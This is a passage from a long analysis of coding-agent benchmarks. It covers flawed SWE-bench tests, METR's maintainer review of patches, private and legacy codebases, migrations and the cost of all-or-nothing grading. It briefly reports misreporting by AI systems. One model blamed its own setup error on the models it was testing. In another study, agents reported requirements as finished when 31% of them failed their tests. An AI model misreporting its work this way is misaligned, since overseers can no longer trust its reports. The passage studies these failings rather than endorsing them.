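In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that had passed. They used a model to write extra tests and to write plausible but wrong patches that showed where more tests were needed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries, or about one in five. For example, 25 patches for one Django task failed whenever a database password was a number, but they had passed because the original test tried only text. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and scores fell by 14.6 points on average.

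The new tests also had faults. Yu and colleagues manually identified 53 tasks where these tests required details of the human solution, and corrected the tests. Leaving those tasks in their original form reduces the average fall to 11.2 points. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the average fall was 16.5 points, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for the opposite error, tests that reject reasonable fixes. They flagged a task only if two models both judged that its tests would do this. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, the only change requested in the issue is that a date field stop crashing on huge numbers, but the test passes only if it returns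 exactly "0-0-0".

They then had a model loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 entries and raise their scores by 7 to 12 percentage points. These gains are upper limits, because loosening a test also lets wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed.

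The same benchmark therefore passes many wrong patches and fails many correct ones. These errors may nearly cancel out on average, but not equally for every agent. All 30 entries changed rank under the stronger tests, and 28 would change rank if every patch that newly passed the looser tests were counted.

A small example shows how much a single score can hide. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 30 of them are broken, and an agent reports 60 passes. Let p be the number of broken tasks it passed and c the number of broken tasks on which its patch was in fact correct. Its true number of successes is

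T = (60 − p) + c

where p and c can each be anything from 0 to 30. In the worst case, the agent passed all 30 broken tasks with wrong patches, and T is 30. In the best case it failed all 30 with correct patches, and T is 90.

Knowing how the tests are faulty narrows the range. Suppose 20 of the broken tasks have tests whose only fault is rejecting some correct patches, and the other 10 have tests whose only fault is accepting some wrong ones. Then at most 10 passes are undeserved and at most 20 failures are unfair, so T lies between 50 and 80. If the agent also solved up to 10 tasks only because it remembered the fixes, its success on unfamiliar code could be as low as 40. These extremes are unlikely, but a second agent with 70 reported passes would not be clearly better.

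### Remedies and their limits

One remedy for contamination is to keep adding new tasks, as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench (2026) do. SWE-bench-Live is the collection by Zhang and colleagues on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so much worse. SWE-rebench's leaderboard marks in red any result that includes tasks older than the model. On 57 tasks from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and nine other systems were within about five points. With so few tasks, chance could move a score by some 12 points either way.

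New batches also make trends hard to follow. AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January batch. The model was no better a month later, but the tasks had changed, and SWE-rebench had also removed an 80-step limit and begun to supply function names that some tests required. New tasks also become old quickly. February's batch already predates all of today's leading models, and models may still be familiar with the projects even when they haven't seen the bugs.

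Private repositories keep solutions out of public training data, and SWE-bench Pro has a set of tasks from companies' private code. But outsiders can't audit these tasks, and audits of the public set suggest outsiders would find many faults. Testing a model through its developer's service also sends the tasks to that developer, so their secrecy depends on what the developer does with them.

Engineers can avoid tasks with existing solutions by writing new ones from scratch, as OpenAI now recommends, but the new prompts may still be vague. *TestJack* (2026) classed 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE as underspecified, although the benchmark's authors had reviewed every prompt. It counted a task as underspecified if the prompt left out a requirement that most of the models that passed had ignored.

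Existing tasks can also be repaired, though this takes time. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI reviewed all of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged ones. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Many of the repairs were small changes to the grading files, so the total isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. When engineers revised an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests.

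In one task, for instance, the tests expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, which the prompt never mentioned. No agent solved it in the earlier runs, but all five systems did after one sentence was added to the prompt. On the 642 remaining tasks, without network access, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9% in October 2026. Flaws in the benchmark evidently caused most of the failures that remained on the old version.

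The fixes in the repaired benchmark are still public and older than the models, so the models may have solved some tasks partly from memory. The best agents also fail fewer than 1% of the tasks, so small differences between their scores mean little. Dan and colleagues could not tell the top four systems apart even on 51 tasks chosen for their difficulty, where Claude Opus 5 resolved 98.0% and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 resolved 52.9%.

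Agents that score high on clean, familiar tasks also don't always score high on new benchmarks. Senior SWE-Bench, a newer benchmark run by Snorkel AI (2026), includes tasks in which the agent must investigate a problem before fixing it. In July, Claude Opus 5 passed the benchmark's behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks in a single try.

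## Expert review of patches that pass the tests

A maintainer may send back a patch that passes fair and thorough tests, for instance because it duplicates code the project already has. In a study published in March 2026, METR had maintainers review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks to find out how often this happens.

### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python code. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI, which had used a single harness to test five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

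The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches on GitHub, much as they would review any pull request, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch, although the style of the code may sometimes have revealed this. They reviewed several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

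The review differed from normal practice in two main ways. Projects usually run automatic checks on every proposed change (continuous integration), but these couldn't run on old snapshots of the code, so the maintainers knew only that the patches had passed some automated tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because no one had told the agents to write any. That favours the agents, since many projects would reject a fix without a test.

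METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this with 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue. The 31 patches were not a random sample. Aggarwal and Hu's audit flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks for overly strict tests, which suggests that the true number is higher. If so, METR somewhat overstates the gap between tests and maintainers.

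### Adjusting for reviewers' noise

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their own project made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of them (68%). Many of the rejected patches must have come close, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

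METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. Benchmark scores don't need this adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

The division is exact only if a good agent patch has the same 68% chance of acceptance as a human one, and if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score for the same 34% could be anywhere from 62% to 42%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognized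 fixes from their own projects, which would raise the baseline and make the agents' adjusted scores too low.

### The size of the gap

After the adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

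| Comparison | Gap in points (standard error) | How much slower acceptance rose, in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
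| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large in every row, so the benchmark clearly overstates the level of success for these projects and models. The exact size of the gap is less certain. It is more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn, but one person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project or from a strict reviewer.

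### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections: the patch had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions; it broke code elsewhere in the project; or it didn't fix the reported problem. The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, notes that many rejections were for basic functional errors of this last kind.

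That is plausible even though the maintainers couldn't run the tests, because Yu and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected about one in five patches that had passed the original tests. For the owner of an old system with few tests, functional errors are a more urgent problem than poor style.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. METR found GPT-5's code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

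METR also converted both measures into time horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each task takes a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
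| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, alongside a model more than a year older. The horizons are rough because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Still, a company choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in August 2025 would have seen almost no difference in their test results on these projects, but a clear difference in the quality of their code.

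### Whether acceptance improved over time

Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Chance could easily produce a difference that large, and METR calls it only weak evidence. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

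Even if the difference is real, passing patches were not necessarily getting worse. The adjusted and unadjusted results imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. If maintainers had accepted half of every model's passing patches, acceptance would have risen by only about 14 points a year.

Some readers doubted that acceptance had risen at all. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post on METR's data, compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. It left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the rest, predicted the missing model's rate and averaged the squared errors. The constant had the lowest error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line. The author concluded that language models had not improved at programming for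 over a year.

The data are too thin for that conclusion, and METR's figures are compatible with both steady improvement and almost none. After taking square roots, the three errors are nearly the same, with typical misses of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points. With only five models, this method tends to favour the simplest description, because a sloping line fitted to four noisy points predicts the fifth badly. The four later models came out within about seven months of each other in 2025. Three of the five belong to Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line, so the series doesn't consistently follow the companies' largest models. In a postscript, Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that no one had measured merge rates as carefully for models newer than Sonnet 4.5.

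Joel Becker, one of the four METR researchers, was more optimistic. According to The Decoder, he argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly. At that rate, the roughly sevenfold gap between Sonnet 4.5's two time horizons would close in 8 to 17 months. This assumes that acceptance improves as fast as test results, which METR's data can't establish. Test scores would also rise in the meantime, so a new model's score could still overstate its acceptance rate by just as much.

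### One attempt without feedback

METR does not claim the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style rejections. The acceptance rates therefore describe unattended agents better than agents working with a developer who can ask for changes. They also aren't forecasts of how often maintainers accept agents' pull requests on GitHub, where people often select and edit the changes before submitting them.

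The lack of continuous integration could have affected the results in either direction. In normal use, an agent could read the failed checks and correct its formatting before anyone looked at the patch. But the checks might also have revealed faults that the maintainers missed.

The issues were also old, so maintainers judged fixes to code that their projects had since changed. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The study covers three well-maintained Python projects, and none has the gaps in documentation or the mix of languages that make legacy systems difficult.

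### Eighteen harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, covers 18 tasks from METR's randomized trial of experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. Their changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the reference patches in the later study.

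Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. The four patches that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the human-written tests had missed. Patches that failed the tests had similar rates of testing, documentation and formatting problems, so in this small sample, passing the tests did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work.

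One of the passing patches added a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji that consist of several codes. The patch passed 26 test cases, but the agent had written its own code to count the characters when the library already had a function for that, and it had added unnecessary checks on the inputs. METR estimated that a person could make the patch mergeable in 15 minutes. The duplicate code does no harm at first, but anyone who later changes how the library counts characters will have to find and change both versions.

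The four passing patches needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers took per task. If those rough estimates are right, an agent's patch can save work even when no maintainer would accept it unchanged, though reviewing it also takes time.

The two studies don't establish that acceptance falls from about half to zero as tasks get longer. Even if maintainers accepted half of all passing patches, they would reject four in a row one time in 16. Unlike those in the later study, the August reviewers required patches to include tests, and they didn't grade any human patches for comparison. Both projects have strict standards, and METR notes that agents might do better where documentation and formatting count for less. Many old business systems are like that, but their reviewers may also lack written standards or reliable tests for judging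 a patch.

### Hand grading of recent models

More recent models have also fallen short when experts graded their work by hand, although the work was of a different kind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

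Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of 11 Epoch tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Building a data tool involves programming, but none of the tasks involves maintaining an old system that other people depend on. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt without human help.

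Epoch's scores also differ from acceptance rates because they give the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfied. A task is ready to automate only at 100%. If a task had ten items and a model had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each one, it would satisfy all ten only about 35% of the time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

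The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models. A maintenance agent would make a similar error if it mistook a fault in its own test setup for a bug in the software.

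A well-described bug report is closer to the clearly defined tasks, so Epoch's averages may understate how well models handle that part of maintenance. The averages may also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

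## Tests on large, old and private codebases

The maintainers in METR's review judged patches to tidy, well-tested projects. Other researchers have tested agents in conditions closer to those of old systems by changing the length of the task, the ownership or age of the code, or how the agent learns what to build. Agents score lower on nearly all of these tests. Messy software may be the reason, but many of the tests also have longer tasks and give no credit for nearly finishing one, which would lower scores on tidy code too.

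### Release-sized changes

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives agents longer tasks. An agent receives one release of a project and the notes for the next release, and must make every change in the notes. The notes for one task, from the data-versioning tool dvc, list eight items, including fixes for a command that silently overwrote existing settings and a progress bar that counted past its own total. On average, the reference patch for a task changes 611 lines in 21 files, and 874 tests check the result.

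The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects with working installations and plenty of tests, so length is the main difference from SWE-bench. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified but resolved only 11 of the 48 releases (22.9%), though the two scores come from different harnesses. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, resolved 25%. The paper's abstract gives that as the best result, but its results table shows higher scores for GLM-4.7 (39.6%) and GLM-5 (37.5%). With so few tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 39%. None of today's leading models is among the 18 tested.

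The size of the codebase can't explain the fall, because these projects average 78,000 lines outside their tests, less than a fifth of the SWE-bench average. The number of changes could explain it. Suppose a release consists of n separate changes, and GPT-5.2 completes each one independently, with the same probability as a SWE-bench Verified task. Its chance of completing the whole release is then

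P = 0.728ⁿ

which is 28% for four changes and 20% for five. GPT-5.2's score is therefore about what one would expect if the average release were as hard as four or five ordinary tasks in a row. The releases that no model resolved had 14.8 linked pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. Real failures aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that a fall of 50 points is possible without any special weakness on long-lived code.

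### Private code

Private code often uses unfamiliar tools and conventions, and models are unlikely to have seen it in training. SWE-bench Pro allows a fairly close comparison of public and private code, because Scale built both sets of tasks in the same way. In Scale's first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 resolved about 23% of the public tasks and 18% of the tasks from startups' private code. GPT-5 resolved about 23% and 15%. The private tasks may also have been inherently harder, and startups' code is rarely old.

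Meta has tested agents on a far larger private codebase. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns developers' sessions with Meta's coding assistant into benchmark tasks. The benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks from the company's monorepo, a single repository that many projects share. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, 47.7% of the tasks are in Hack, a language Meta developed from PHP, and 18.9% are in Python.

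The agent receives the developer's exact words. Many prompts use unexplained internal names or identify earlier changes only by number. Others ask the agent to find an existing example and apply the same pattern throughout the code. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and new features are both more common than bug fixes.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42.9%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a point of Opus 4.6, too close for the benchmark to rank the three. These scores are well below the 80.9% that was then the best result on SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark's tasks are old and public. On two successive batches of new public tasks from SWE-rebench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% and 65.3%, about the same as at Meta. The harnesses and tasks differ, but these results don't suggest that Meta's private code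 was much harder for the model than unfamiliar public code.

However, Harvest's selection process probably raises its scores. Each task comes from a session in which the developer typed one prompt, and the resulting change was later approved and merged. The benchmark therefore favours requests that an agent has already handled on the first attempt. The median change is also small, at 39 lines in two files.

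Meta can't restore its codebase to an earlier date, as SWE-bench does with its repositories, because Meta's search services cover only recent code and some of its command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days. Jha and colleagues therefore made each task by undoing one past change in the current code. They dropped changes that couldn't be undone cleanly because of later work, so code under constant revision is probably rarer in Harvest than in the monorepo.

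Agents have scored lower on two newer collections. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on private production code that the company licensed from other businesses. Its tasks include correcting billing, calculating taxes and migrating customers, often across several services. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, had the highest score in September 2026, at 38.8%. These tasks resemble legacy maintenance more closely than Harvest does, but there are only ten of them, so one unusually hard task can move a score by several points.

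The other collection suggests that privacy isn't the main cause of such low scores. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) presents 242 tasks from developers' sessions in 61 public repositories, and the best combination of model and harness solved 39.3%. Its task statements draw on a whole episode of work, including requirements the developer added along the way, so each task is larger than the one in the developer's opening message.

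### Whole-repository migrations

Owners of old systems often want to replace a language or build tool that few people still support. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 such migrations, including rewriting C libraries in Rust and replacing the build tool Maven with Gradle. The projects range from 800 to 358,000 lines and include the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. Agents had 6 to 30 hours per task and could run the original program for comparison.

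Ordinary tests can't grade this work, because the original program passes all of them. An agent that returned the repository unchanged would get full marks. The benchmark therefore grades each submission in three stages:

1. A model compares the old and new code and checks whether the old technology is really gone. Failing any criterion means a score of zero.
2. The new program must pass every check recorded from the original's behaviour. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks.
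3. Six agents each spend up to an hour looking for a remaining difference. An objection counts only if the agent supplies a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

Eight models, at various reasoning settings, made 520 attempts in all.

| Result | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not migrated, some recorded checks fail | 150 | 29% |
| Not migrated, all recorded checks pass | 30 | 6% |
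| Migrated, some recorded checks fail | 252 | 48% |
| Migrated, but an agent found a difference | 60 | 12% |
| Passed all three stages | 28 | 5% |

Without the first stage, the benchmark would have given full marks on its recorded checks to 30 attempts that hadn't completed the task. Some of these were more than crude copies. In the migration of cmark, a text-formatting library, from C to Rust, five attempts passed every recorded check but reproduced the C code statement by statement, keeping the manual memory management that the move to Rust should have removed.

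A model makes that judgement, so it could be wrong. Two researchers outside the project independently classified 156 of the attempts and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements the model was stricter than the researchers, and 12 of those 14 would have failed the recorded checks anyway. Errors in the first stage therefore can't account for many of the failures.

Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 5 of the 20 migrations at its most successful setting. The results date from August 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents were much better at replacing build tools than languages. Across all attempts, the average score was 31.4 out of 100 for build tools and 5.6 for languages. The benchmark gives partial credit only in the third stage.

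SQLite and zlib are old, but they are also well documented and carefully maintained. The benchmark does show one way to check a replacement when the old system lacks tests. If the old system still runs, an organization can record what it does and compare the replacement against those records. This method also preserves old bugs, which may be what the users want.

### Old PHP files

A developer may also paste one old file into a chat assistant and ask for a modern version. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026), an October study, tested this on 100 files from WordPress 4.0, released in 2014. Five models had to update each file to PHP 8.3 while preserving its behaviour. The models were given only that file and couldn't run the code.

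The researchers then ran 630 hidden checks on the results and on the untouched files. They also tested Rector, a program that updates PHP code using fixed rules.

| Version of the files | Files that pass every check | Working files broken | Faulty files fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 |
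| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 |

Leaving the code unchanged beat every model in this test, though it would score zero on SWE-bench, where every task contains a known fault. Most of the outdated code still worked, and only 37 of the 511 outdated features that Rector had identified needed to change for PHP 8.3. Of the 73 working files that needed no change, the models broke between 26 and 44.

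Many of the errors had nothing to do with WordPress. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, declared a return type that PHP forbids for one special method, so the whole file failed to load. An agent that ran the file once would have seen the error. The study gave models one attempt at old code without any feedback, so it can't show how well a coding agent would do. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers chose files for their many outdated features.

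A simple syntax check missed some of the damage. When the researchers restored the original version of every file that failed the check, the best result rose only to 69. The remaining failures included public properties that had become private and a function that returned the number 123 where other code expected text. Such errors matter more in a legacy system, where the code that depends on the old behaviour may be in another program.

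None of these findings transfer directly to a COBOL system on a mainframe, because models were trained on a great deal of public PHP, including WordPress itself, and anyone can run WordPress on a laptop.

### Requirements held by colleagues

On most benchmarks, the task description is supposed to contain everything the agent needs. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), an agent in a simulated company starts with only a short handoff note and must get the rest from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues, who each know only part of it and sometimes contradict one another. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. The note averages just over 200 words, and the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average (KIberblick, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, 2026).

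The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments. Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it didn't return to questions that a colleague had put off. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

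Xuan also gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. Their test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments than before. Scattering the requirements therefore reduced the agents' partial progress considerably, but it doesn't explain why they finished so few assignments.

That result is odd, because a rise from 63% to 79% on the tests should have raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 8% to about 27% if assignments consisted of independent requirements of similar difficulty. Most assignments probably contain at least one requirement that agents miss even when they have it in writing. Those requirements may be hard, or their tests may be faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Pro. An audit of the tests could show which explanation is right.

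*SWE-Clar* (2026) uses real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork to compare how well agents build new software from complete and incomplete requirements. Agents did worse when requirements were incomplete, and letting them ask the client questions recovered only part of the loss. Agents could answer a question about a requirement correctly and still fail to implement it. That fits the SWE-CoWork finding that agents need more than information to complete the work.

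### Long tasks and all-or-nothing grading

The newer tests apply SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule to tasks with many more ways to fail. Several also include a partial measure of how close failed attempts came. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports both measures for Stripe Evals, a November benchmark of work on payment systems.

| Test | Partial measure | Complete success |
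|---|---|---|
| Xuan, two leading models | 63% of fail-to-pass tests | under 8% of assignments |
| Stripe Evals, all runs | 78.1% average score | 29.4% of runs |
| SWE Refactor Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 92.8% of recorded checks | 25% of migrations |
| Le and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 34.0% with partial credit | 25% of releases |

In the last row, unlike the others, partial credit adds only nine points. Le and colleagues give credit for each fail-to-pass test that an agent's patch passes, but none if the patch breaks something that worked before. For most of the unresolved releases, the patch must therefore have broken something or passed few of those tests, so all-or-nothing grading isn't the main reason for the low scores in that row.

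Near misses were common in the migrations. Among the 340 attempts that replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen attempts failed exactly one check. In one website migration, four models failed the same check out of 21,769 because the new site's home page had a different address from the old one, which would break users' bookmarks. In another migration, five models produced a software package with a blank public description, which a person could fix in minutes.

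A near miss matters less when a developer handles the result. An unsupervised agent that breaks every bookmark has failed, but a nearly complete migration with a list of failed checks may save a developer weeks. The third stage is even stricter. One agent found that the original version of a data-file reader accepted a comma as the decimal point in a time, but the new version didn't. We don't know how many migrations by human teams would pass six such searches.

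If a long task has 15 independent parts and is graded all-or-nothing, an agent that completes each part 80% of the time will pass about 4% of the time. At 97% per part, it will pass 63% of the time. A rise from 80% to 97% on a benchmark of short tasks could therefore accompany a much larger improvement on long ones, even though the short benchmark may seem nearly saturated.

There are signs of such a jump in simulated office work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) counts a nine-hour workday as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The best models can evidently score well above zero on a long task even under strict grading. But office duties differ from software maintenance, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5.2 would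 do in Xuan's simulated company.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Scores on two benchmarks can differ because of the code, the length of the tasks or the grading. To isolate one feature of messy work, an experiment must change that feature and keep the tasks and tests the same. Two experiments described earlier did this, as did parts of SWE-EVO and SWE-CoWork.

| Change to the same tasks | Models | Effect |
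|---|---|---|
| Short, casual requests instead of full issue reports (Kim and colleagues) | Average of seven | 6.4 points lower |
| New names and rewritten code in familiar projects (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2 points lower |
| Release notes without the text of linked issues (Le and colleagues) | Average of ten, in two harnesses | 2.7 points lower |
| Requirements spread among colleagues (Xuan) | GPT-6 Astra | About 16 points lower on tests, no difference in completed assignments |

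All of these effects are much smaller than GPT-5.2's 50-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-EVO. Task length and the number of requirements therefore seem to explain most of the large gaps, while the messy features tested so far seem to explain smaller ones. The third effect is small partly because scores were already low. The ten models resolved only about 11% of the releases even with the linked text, so a 2.7-point drop eliminated about a quarter of their successes.

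The effects could also add up. Work on an old system may involve vague requests, unfamiliar names and knowledge scattered among several people all at once. No experiment in the table combines these problems or removes a project's tests or documentation. A more direct experiment would have agents make the same changes in two copies of one system, one complete and one without its tests and documentation, and grade both with the same hidden checks. The migrations and the PHP files have no clean version for comparison, so we can't tell from their low scores how much of the difficulty comes from the age of the code.

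### Better tools and context

Better tools close some of the gap, but how much depends on the model. On SWE-EVO, GLM-5 resolved 8.3% of the releases with the OpenHands harness and 37.5% with SWE-agent. GLM-4.7 rose from 4.2% to 39.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 25% with both. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* also found that the effect of the harness depended strongly on the model. A low score on a hard benchmark may therefore mean only that the harness didn't suit the model.

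At Meta, Jha and colleagues found that an advanced harness solved more tasks than a basic one. The advanced harness had about three times as many tools, including tools for navigating the code and diagnosing errors. They also added files in which developers described the conventions and build details of their part of the codebase. These files raised the basic harness's score by 6.4 points, partly by pointing the agent to specialized tools, but made its runs about 32% slower. The files didn't help the advanced harness and sometimes made it slightly worse.

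Written context may thus partly substitute for good tools. But Meta's developers could write these files because they knew the code. If a legacy system's original developers have left, someone would first have to recover that knowledge, and better search tools can't find rules that no one recorded.

Companies that sell tools for large codebases make stronger claims. Sourcegraph's *CodeScaleBench* tests agents on codebases with millions of lines, and the company reports that agents with high-quality code search did far better than those that used only local files. This result agrees with Meta's, but it needs independent confirmation because Sourcegraph sells code search. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company DesignVerse found agents working on legacy systems used the firms' existing code less than 60% of the time.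 Reviewers at METR saw the same fault when an agent rewrote a function that the library already had. But DesignVerse's percentage means little unless we know how often the firms' own developers reuse existing code.

Checking the finished work may help as much as adding context. In the PHP study, a syntax check that restored the original of any rejected file raised the number of working files from 58 to 69 for GPT-5 Codex, without a better model or any knowledge of WordPress. In the migrations, the agent searches that found a remaining difference took a median of 17 minutes. An organization could run the same search before accepting a migration and send the failures back for repair. SWE Refactor Bench gave agents only one attempt, so its scores don't include repairs they could have made after such a search.

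## Tests in which agents build on their own earlier changes

In nearly all the tests described so far, the agent changes code that people wrote, a program grades the change, and the next task starts from a fresh copy of the developers' code. Even SWE-EVO, whose tasks are the size of a full release, starts each one this way. If an agent breaks something the tests don't cover, or writes code that is hard to extend, the reset removes a problem that would stay in a real project and affect later work.

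Suppose each change has a 95% chance of preserving all earlier behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that 20 changes in a row all do so is

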